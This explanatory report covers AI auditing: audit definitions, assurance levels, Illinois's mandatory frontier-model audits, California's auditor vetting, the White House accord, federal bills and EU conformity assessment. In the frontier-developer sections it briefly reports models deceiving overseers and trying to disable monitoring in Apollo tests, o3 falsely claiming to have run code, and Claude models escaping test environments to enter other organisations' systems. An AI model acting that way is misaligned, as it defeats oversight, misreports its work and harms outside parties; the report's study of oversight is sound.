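# AI auditing: who audits AI systems, against which standards, and what the number of audits shows

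## What an AI audit is and what an audit regime consists of

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. It ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a social network's feed, or a general-purpose model sold by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Audits exist because customers, regulators and the public cannot see most of what determines whether such a system is safe or fair, and the company that can see it has a financial interest in the conclusion.

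Some audits are already compulsory. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023 (*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, 2026), and European Union law requires the largest online platforms to undergo an audit every year. In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, but these pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

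### Audits and their neighbours

People use the word "audit" loosely. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, Bogen (2025) complains that policymakers and companies often treat auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance as interchangeable. The research literature is inconsistent too. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how AI systems connect with other components and with their surroundings. They kept 58, nearly two-thirds of which proposed or sketched a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. They also found large gaps when they compared AI auditing with aerospace, where an external auditor works to a standard and tests the whole aircraft system when the requirement concerns the whole system.

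The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it shows that the audit criteria are met. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard, a company's own policy or a claim in its advertising. ISO's definition suits most fields, and the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces it in its glossary entry *Audit*.

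An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does. *Audit Cards* (2025) describes it as the assessment run on the model during an audit. For example, if a laboratory asks a model 500 virology questions and records 310 correct answers, it has run an evaluation. The result becomes audit evidence once an auditor compares the score with a limit the developer had promised to respect, checks that the test was sound, and concludes whether the developer kept the promise.

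Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people try to make a system misbehave. For example, ten testers might spend a week trying to get a bank's chatbot to reveal other customers' addresses, and report which tricks worked. Bogen points out that some red teams look for harms nobody foresaw while others check whether a particular safeguard holds, and that the two jobs call for different testers and methods. An auditor can use the findings of either as evidence, but still has to judge whether the chatbot meets a requirement.

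Certification is a formal statement that a product or a management system conforms to a standard, usually after an audit. A software company might obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), audits under that standard check whether management processes exist and do not address whether staff understand the AI. A company could in principle hold the certificate and still sell a poor model.

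A company can also review its own AI systems. Large companies often organise risk management in three lines, and *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies this scheme to AI developers. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the first two and reports shortcomings to the governing body. At a bank, internal auditors might examine whether the credit-scoring team followed the bank's own testing policy. ISO counts this as an audit because the auditors are not responsible for the work they review. Internal audits can improve a company a good deal, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that companies rarely share the results with outsiders, who in any case do not regard such audits as credible and independent.

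### Who does the audit, and what they look at

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, examines it. For example, a hospital might send its own engineers to inspect the maker of a diagnostic tool before buying the tool. In a third-party audit, an independent outside organisation examines it. ERA lists certifiers and government agencies among these third parties.

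Writers on AI disagree about whether to call a paid outside firm a second-party, external or third-party auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes all of the developer's contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second party and reserves "third party" for auditors who have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired firm an "external" auditor and likewise reserves "third party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the auditee did not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) acknowledges both usages.

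The disagreement is about payment. Under ISO's usage, a third-party auditor is any auditor separate from both the auditee and its customers, regardless of who pays. This is convenient because whether payment biases the auditor's judgement can then be investigated rather than settled by definition. Auditors can also lose independence in other ways. Bogen would also ask whether the company controls which systems the auditor examines, which questions the auditor may ask, and how much of the findings others can read.

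An audit can cover a model, a deployed system or an organisation. The model is the trained network on its own. The deployed system also includes everything around the model, such as instructions, filters, connected tools and the people who act on its output. An audit of an organisation covers its policies, records, security and who makes decisions. *Audit Cards* makes roughly the same division between model, application and governance audits.

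A finding about one of these does not carry over to the others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the assumption that it does an abstraction error and describe several examples. An auditor may clear a company's flagship product without examining an internal version that has fewer restrictions. Engineers may relax a filter or connect a new tool, which changes the system's behaviour even though the audited model stays the same. Or the public interface may be well defended while the servers that store the model are badly defended, so a thief could steal the model and run it without any of the safeguards. Yet Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3 per cent the full system. Orderly paperwork at the company level is also weak evidence about any particular model. Mökander (2023),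 in *Auditing of AI*, separates technology-oriented from process-oriented audits and argues that a workable procedure needs elements of both.

### The chain from duty to consequence

An audit regime is the set of arrangements under which audits happen repeatedly and affect what companies do. It has eight parts: a duty or incentive to be audited, criteria, an auditor, access, evidence, a conclusion, publication and a consequence.

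The first link in an audit regime is whether the audit is statutory or voluntary. When *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Institute for Future Initiatives, The University of Tokyo, 2023) appeared, Japan had no statutory audit specifically for AI, and its auditors had to plan the purpose, scope and timing of each audit case by case. The White House agreement of December 2026 gives an incentive and a date for hiring but leaves most of the later links undecided.

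The EU's platform audits are an example of a fuller audit regime. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), a very large platform or search engine must arrange an audit at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor after checking that the firm meets conditions on independence and expertise, and must give the auditor access to its documents, algorithms, test environments and staff. The auditor designs the methods without the platform's influence, although the criteria build on benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each legal obligation. Regulators receive the report and may use it as one source among several, and a version of it is made public.

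Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants for warehouse jobs and passes the top third to a recruiter. A city law requires employers to have such tools audited every year, and the tool must select each group of applicants at a rate at least 80 per cent as high as the rate for the group it selects most often. The vendor hires an outside audit firm, gives it a year of scores with the sex of each applicant, and lets it submit test applications. The records show that the tool passed 36 per cent of the men and 27 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.75. To find out whether the tool itself causes the gap, the firm submits 2,000 pairs of applications that differ only in details hinting at the applicant's sex, and the gap persists. The firm concludes that the tool fails. Employers must post a summary of the report on their websites, and the city forbids them to use the tool until the vendor has changed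 it and it passes a new audit. If the vendor had released only three months of data from one friendly employer, the ratio might have been 0.9. Employers could also have ignored the finding, even though it was correct, if the city had no power to ban the tool.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion is meant to give. Accountants distinguish two degrees, and their terms have begun to appear in AI auditing. The main source is IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial accounts. It bases the distinction on engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives the wrong conclusion when the information is materially wrong.

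For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the tool met the 80 per cent criterion last year." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk and words the conclusion negatively, such as "Nothing came to our attention that makes us believe the tool failed the criterion." The second sentence sounds like the first to a casual reader, but it can be accurate even if the practitioner looked in few places, though the IAASB requires that the work raise the reader's confidence by more than a trivial amount. Neither conclusion is a guarantee. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW, stresses that the risk never falls to zero, and the European Commission, which requires reasonable assurance in platform audits, describes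 it as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence.

How much testing reasonable assurance takes depends on the starting point. Auditors break the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts, which textbooks multiply:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it as well. Suppose 60 per cent of hiring tools of a certain kind treat men and women unequally, and vendors' own checks overlook half of those cases. An auditor who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a tool of this kind needs a detection risk of no more than 0.05 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.17, so the auditor's tests may miss at most one faulty tool in six. In practice, auditors set these values largely by judgement. AI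 auditors have less to base that judgement on because, as Verma and colleagues note, their field lacks the established tools and metrics of financial auditing.

For financial statements, accountants use the word "audit" only for work that gives reasonable assurance, and call work that gives limited assurance a "review". By that standard, much of what is called AI auditing would be a review at best. The IAASB does not count carrying out procedures agreed with the client, or giving advice, as assurance, so a consultancy that runs tests chosen by its client and reports the scores has done an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for developers of the most capable models, called the AI Assurance Levels, which includes levels above reasonable assurance.

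### Where AI auditing came from

Modern company audits date from 1844, when the British Parliament required directors to give investors audited accounts. AI auditing took at least as much from the "audit study", a kind of field experiment that social scientists have run since the 1950s, as Mökander recounts. In these experiments, they vary one characteristic of otherwise similar people and observe how others respond to them. In the best-known example, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to receive a callback than those with black-sounding names.

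The method is easy to apply to software because an outsider can vary the input and record the output without permission. A 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*, gave the research its name. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, and reported bias against black defendants. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. These studies were independent and based on evidence, but they lacked agreed criteria and privileged access. *Outsider Oversight* notes that people do not conventionally call such work auditing, despite what it exposed.

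Researchers began to design audits as institutions in 2020, when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for internal audits before release. Proposals for third-party audits followed. Practice lagged behind these proposals, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) quotes Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute as saying that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". By September 2026, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* listed proposals for mandatory audits of particular uses, certification by independent verification organisations (outside bodies that check models against set requirements), government approval before release, and assessors stationed inside AI companies.

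AI auditing draws on two traditions whose aims still conflict. Audit studies in the social sciences are often adversarial and succeed when they expose something. Professional audits mainly provide reassurance, and Mökander takes up the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of them as a "ritual of verification". A regime modeled on professional audits can produce many reports that uncover very little.

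### Five measures

Five quantities describe the amount of auditing in a regime and its results. The audit count is the number of audits that auditors perform or publish in a period, with no adjustment for scope or quality. Audit frequency is the number of audits per unit per period, such as per system per year. Coverage is the share of the systems or companies in scope that have been audited. The detection rate is the probability that an audit finds a serious problem if one exists, or one minus what accountants call detection risk. The remediation rate is the share of reported problems that the auditee fixes.

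Suppose a city's law applies to 200 hiring tools, and auditors complete 30 audits in a year on 20 of them, because ten vendors have their tool audited twice. The audit count is 30, the frequency is 0.15 audits per tool per year, and the coverage is 10 per cent. If 10 of the 30 audits concerned a tool with a serious problem and the auditors found it in 4 of those 10, the detection rate is 40 per cent. If vendors then repaired 3 of the 4 reported problems, the remediation rate is 75 per cent. Anyone with a list of published reports can work out the count, but the detection rate is much harder to calculate because it requires knowing about the six audits in which the auditors missed a problem.

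## Who audits the developers of the most capable models

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even counting their audits is hard, because most outside checks on them are evaluations, not audits. No American law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit until 2028. Until then, outside testers work largely by invitation, and the company has a large say in which model they test, for how long, and what they may publish.

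### Who does the checking now

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task an AI model can finish on its own. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and work out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In August 2025, they put that length at a little over two hours for OpenAI's GPT-5. METR concluded from this and other evidence that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by, for example, sabotaging its developer or copying itself beyond human control. But METR could not check several of OpenAI's statements about how it had trained the model, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

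Later that year METR did something closer to an audit. Anthropic had argued in a report that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and METR reviewed the argument and published its opinion. It agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. But Anthropic had chosen the claim under review, and no law required the review.

Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive the people who run them. A typical test gives a model a goal, lets it discover that its developers plan to replace it, and records whether it tries to disable its monitoring and then lies about it. In 2025 Apollo examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it often deceived, and advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Apollo had no power to stop a release, and it did not examine the rest of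 the company.

Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, builds software for searching large records of model behaviour. Its researchers examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that the model often claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. The finding did not show whether OpenAI's procedures should have caught the problem or whether OpenAI fixed it.

Governments also test models. The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its staff test models for skills such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and try to break the safeguards meant to keep users from exploiting those skills. AISI is not a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it does not certify models as safe.

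Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials examine new models before release for risks to cybersecurity and national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The following month, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies for such early access. The signed order allows 30 days for the voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it is a short time to examine how a company of several thousand people manages risk, which the order does not ask for.

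Accounting and certification firms examine how developers are managed. In January 2025 the American certification firm Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management processes and not the models themselves. Specialist security firms such as Irregular do work closer to that of METR and Apollo. They test how well models can hack and how well safeguards withstand attack.

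The skills needed to audit a frontier developer are spread across different organisations. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins warns clients that financial auditors and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the law requires. It suggests that developers start looking for an auditor now.

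### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

The audit rule applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with no revenue would therefore be exempt from the audit even if it spent billions of dollars on a model, although some of the law's other duties would apply to it.

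The company must retain an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets both conditions, whichever is later. The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section centers on the frontier AI framework, a document in which the developer sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

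The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must also follow the framework. But the developer sets the thresholds itself, and the Act sets no maximum level of risk. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through 60 per cent of the steps in making a dangerous virus. If its newest model manages 55 per cent and the developer adds no safeguards, the auditor can still report that it complied, even if most virologists would have set the threshold at 30 per cent.

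Latham & Watkins describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act, but the text limits it to Section 10. An auditor following the text would not examine the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, which is in Section 15, or the whistleblower protections, which are also set out separately. Section 10 does cover more than the framework. It requires companies to publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An ambitious auditor could interpret that last rule broadly. If a company has announced that its model cannot help a terrorist, checking compliance arguably means checking whether the company had reasonable grounds for saying so.

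The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The report must describe the methods and information the auditor used, and the lead auditor signs it. The Act bars financial ties between the auditor and the developer and forbids payment that depends on the result.

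The audit clause sets no date by which the auditor must deliver the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. A company that retains its first auditor in January 2028 could therefore publish the result much later without missing the 30-day deadline.

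The developer decides what to redact from the report and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials can request the report, but the Illinois General Assembly gave them access only "with redactions". The law firm DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), also found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. The developer only has to keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

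The Act gives officials no clear right to see what was redacted from an audit report, even if they suspect that it is important. Yet it exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the two state bodies from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to hold some. Perhaps a company will hand one over, or the Attorney General will obtain one in a lawsuit.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. Embarrassment may deter companies more than the fine, which makes the redactions even more important.

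California and New York have very similar laws on frontier developers, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but neither requires an audit. Developers only have to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess risks. Illinois also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state designates one. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that this route is stricter than in the other two states, because the federal rule would have to include independent audits. The Act would also require those audits to cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit appears to leave out. No such federal rule exists yet. Wilson Sonsini also thinks the audit requirement makes the Illinois law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the other two.

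### California and Virginia: who counts as an auditor

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not say who judges it. California has begun to set up a way to judge auditors' competence, but does not require anyone to use it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider at least whether the applicant can assess risks and explain its methods, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest,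 and is free of the assessed company's control. The grounds that the agency must consider for removing an IVO include misrepresentation in an audit report, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies before it settles the criteria, and it must publish the criteria. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards, methods and funding, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The law does not require anyone to publish the audits.

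The California law states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in the state, although *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, presents the law as California "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks". The practical incentive to get an audit is modest. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

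AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. A hospital or bank that wants an audit can use the registry to see who offers one. Miranda Bogen of CDT told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI also welcomed the laws but would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

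Virginia is at an earlier stage and has committed only to a study. Its SB 384 directs state officials to examine whether an IVO framework would be feasible and what effects it would have, according to DLA Piper.

An obvious improvement would be for Illinois to require its auditors to hold a designation, either California's or its own. As the laws stand, a developer in Illinois can choose an auditor that no public body has vetted, while an IVO in California may find that no developer wants to hire it. California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audits begin, so the first auditors in Illinois will probably start work before California has designated many IVOs.

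### The White House accord

The only audit commitment by frontier developers with a date in 2026 is voluntary. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord, which Trump posted on Truth Social. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the signed text, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, and to ensure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".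 An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The concern about break-ins came from earlier incidents. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models got beyond their test environments. An auditor of the controls could ask why the test environment had an open route to the internet, who noticed, and how long it took, which someone testing only the finished model would have little reason to ask.

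The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. The accord's text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the signing that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

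The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce a plan for their technical controls by that date. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

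Awkwardly, each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have the standards against which the auditor would judge its controls. This could help if the auditor points out weaknesses in the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write the standards then has a stake in them. The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September it was to assess whether controls work, which is an audit task. The newer wording, "monitor model safety", could mean that or testing models from time to time, although the September phrase "auditor or evaluator" already allowed a company to hire a firm that only tests models.

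There is no deadline for finishing the audits, and Stan lists none for publication, so a company could meet the commitment in full by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December. The number of the six companies that have hired an auditor by 1 January 2027 will therefore be almost no indication of their safety.

### Bills before Congress

Several federal proposals would go further, and none of them is law. They differ mainly in who would do the examining.

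The Great American AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft by two House members (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2 June 2026). According to DLA Piper, it would require large frontier developers to retain a private auditor, called an independent verification organization (IVO), and the federal government would license and oversee the IVOs. This would combine Illinois's duty to be audited with California's vetting of auditors.

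Three other proposals would give government a larger role. The news outlet Transformer compared them in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An assessor's findings would then carry much more weight than they do today, because a bad result could keep a product off the market.
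- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. This leaves open which criteria an assessor would apply.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

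None of these three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits would presumably continue alongside them. A developer might then have both a private auditor reviewing its framework and a government evaluator testing its models.

### Private auditors or government auditors

The idea behind IVOs predates these bills. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that did not achieve the outcomes.

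Private auditing is appealing largely for practical reasons. A private organisation can pay salaries closer to those of AI companies, hire in weeks, and change its tests when a new kind of model appears, without waiting for a legislature. Several organisations can also try different methods, which is useful because nobody is sure which methods work. If one government laboratory did all the testing, a flaw in its method would affect every result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) counts diversity of perspectives and expertise among the benefits of outside assessment, and warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure.

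The main worry is that companies will shop for a lenient auditor. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this, but a government can discipline an auditor only for mistakes it can recognise. If an IVO reports that a model cannot help to make a nerve agent, the agency needs chemists, engineers who can draw out a model's hidden abilities, and access to the model itself to judge that report. Without these, it can check only that the IVO filed its paperwork. Private auditing therefore saves the government work, but the government still needs almost everything it would take to run the test itself.

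Government auditors have advantages that no licence can give private auditors. They can work with classified knowledge about weapons, which they need to tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct. A legislature can give them the power to demand documents and stop a release. They also do not depend on fees from the company they examine.

Government reviews are open to other pressures, however. The federal review period fell from 90 days to 30 during an industry campaign against heavier oversight. Governments also buy AI models, including for their armed forces, and a government that wants a model quickly may not want to learn that it is unsafe. The public may also know less about a government review than about a private audit. In September 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,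 pressed the administration to share its framework for overseeing frontier AI, arguing that a government that reviews models needs public oversight itself.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends a middle position, the approach of California's existing law on frontier developers. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies are then responsible for verifying. California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, as the report acknowledges, so for now the approach depends more on trusting companies than on verifying what they disclose.

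Different auditors can handle different questions. Government testers should assess whether a model can help someone build a weapon, since they hold the relevant secrets and can act on the answer. Private firms could learn to check whether a company follows its own procedures, month after month and across thousands of staff, because this is ordinary audit work. But public oversight of private auditors requires that officials can read the auditors' findings. Illinois, the only state to require the audits, has not clearly given its officials that right.

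## Who audits high-risk AI systems and online platforms in Europe

The European Union checks AI in three ways, which differ widely in how much they rely on outside auditors. The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" systems to show that the systems meet its requirements before selling them, but most makers can do the assessment themselves. For the most capable general-purpose models, a voluntary code calls for developers to bring in outside evaluators. Only the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires independent audits every year.

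### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes biometrics, education, hiring and credit scoring. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside check under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out this assessment.

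The European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces the provision that divides the auditing of high-risk AI systems between their makers and notified bodies. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended parts of that provision and postponed the dates.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
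| Biometric systems | The maker, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A vendor of hiring software will therefore need no outside auditor in Europe, although New York City requires one for the same kind of tool. The vendor checks that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. These steps come from Annex VI of the Act, which the British law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The annex does not require anyone other than the system's builders to check the system, so some of these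 assessments would not even be first-party audits in ISO's sense. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Makers of biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd or infers emotions, may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards (the official European standards for meeting the Act) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Because the standards are late, every new biometric system will need an outside assessment until they appear. After that, any maker that follows them can avoid one. In an outside assessment, a notified body examines the maker's quality management system and technical documentation. The maker can choose any notified body, unless the system is for police, immigration or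 asylum authorities, in which case a public regulator carries out the assessment.

The 2026 amendments seem to take this choice away from some of the largest companies. If a company builds a high-risk biometric system on its own general-purpose model, or into a very large online platform, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, is responsible for the outside assessment. The AI Office must give the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and which the Commission can dismiss if it does the job badly. The company still pays the notified body directly, but presumably cannot choose a lenient one.

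For AI in regulated products, existing product law determines who checks the AI requirements. The maker of a medical device often already uses a notified body, which checks the AI requirements as part of the same procedure. But adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the maker to use a notified body. If product law allows toy makers to certify their own toys by following harmonised standards, they can continue to do so, provided they also follow standards covering all the AI requirements. The amendments also removed machinery from this procedure. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

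A maker that substantially modifies its system needs a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Under Article 44 of the Act, a notified body's certificate is valid for at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for listed uses, and the body can extend it only after re-assessing the system.

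### Later dates and missing assessors

The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them six days before that date because the standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

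Many systems will remain unassessed after the new dates. The requirements do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. For example, a vendor that sells the first copy of a CV-ranking program in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without assessing it. This gives vendors a reason to release products early and describe later changes as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

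To become a notified body, an organisation applies to the designating authority in its member state. It must show that it is independent, competent, free of conflicts of interest and adequately protected against cyberattacks, according to the Act's text in DATUREX's *Recital 126*. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. The authority then monitors the body, which must update its documentation after any relevant change.

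Each designation covers only certain kinds of AI, specified by a list of codes that the European Parliament and Council added. Some codes are for the product or biometric use, and others are for the underlying technology. A body with the codes for remote biometric identification and for machine-learning systems that process images and video could assess a face-recognition camera, but not a program that infers emotions from a voice. Another code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents, although a body would probably struggle to demonstrate much experience with them.

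Probably no bodies had been designated for AI by the end of 2026. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned earlier that year that designation might not be able to start until early 2027, because EU and national legislation had to come first. Article 35 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to keep a public list of designated bodies.

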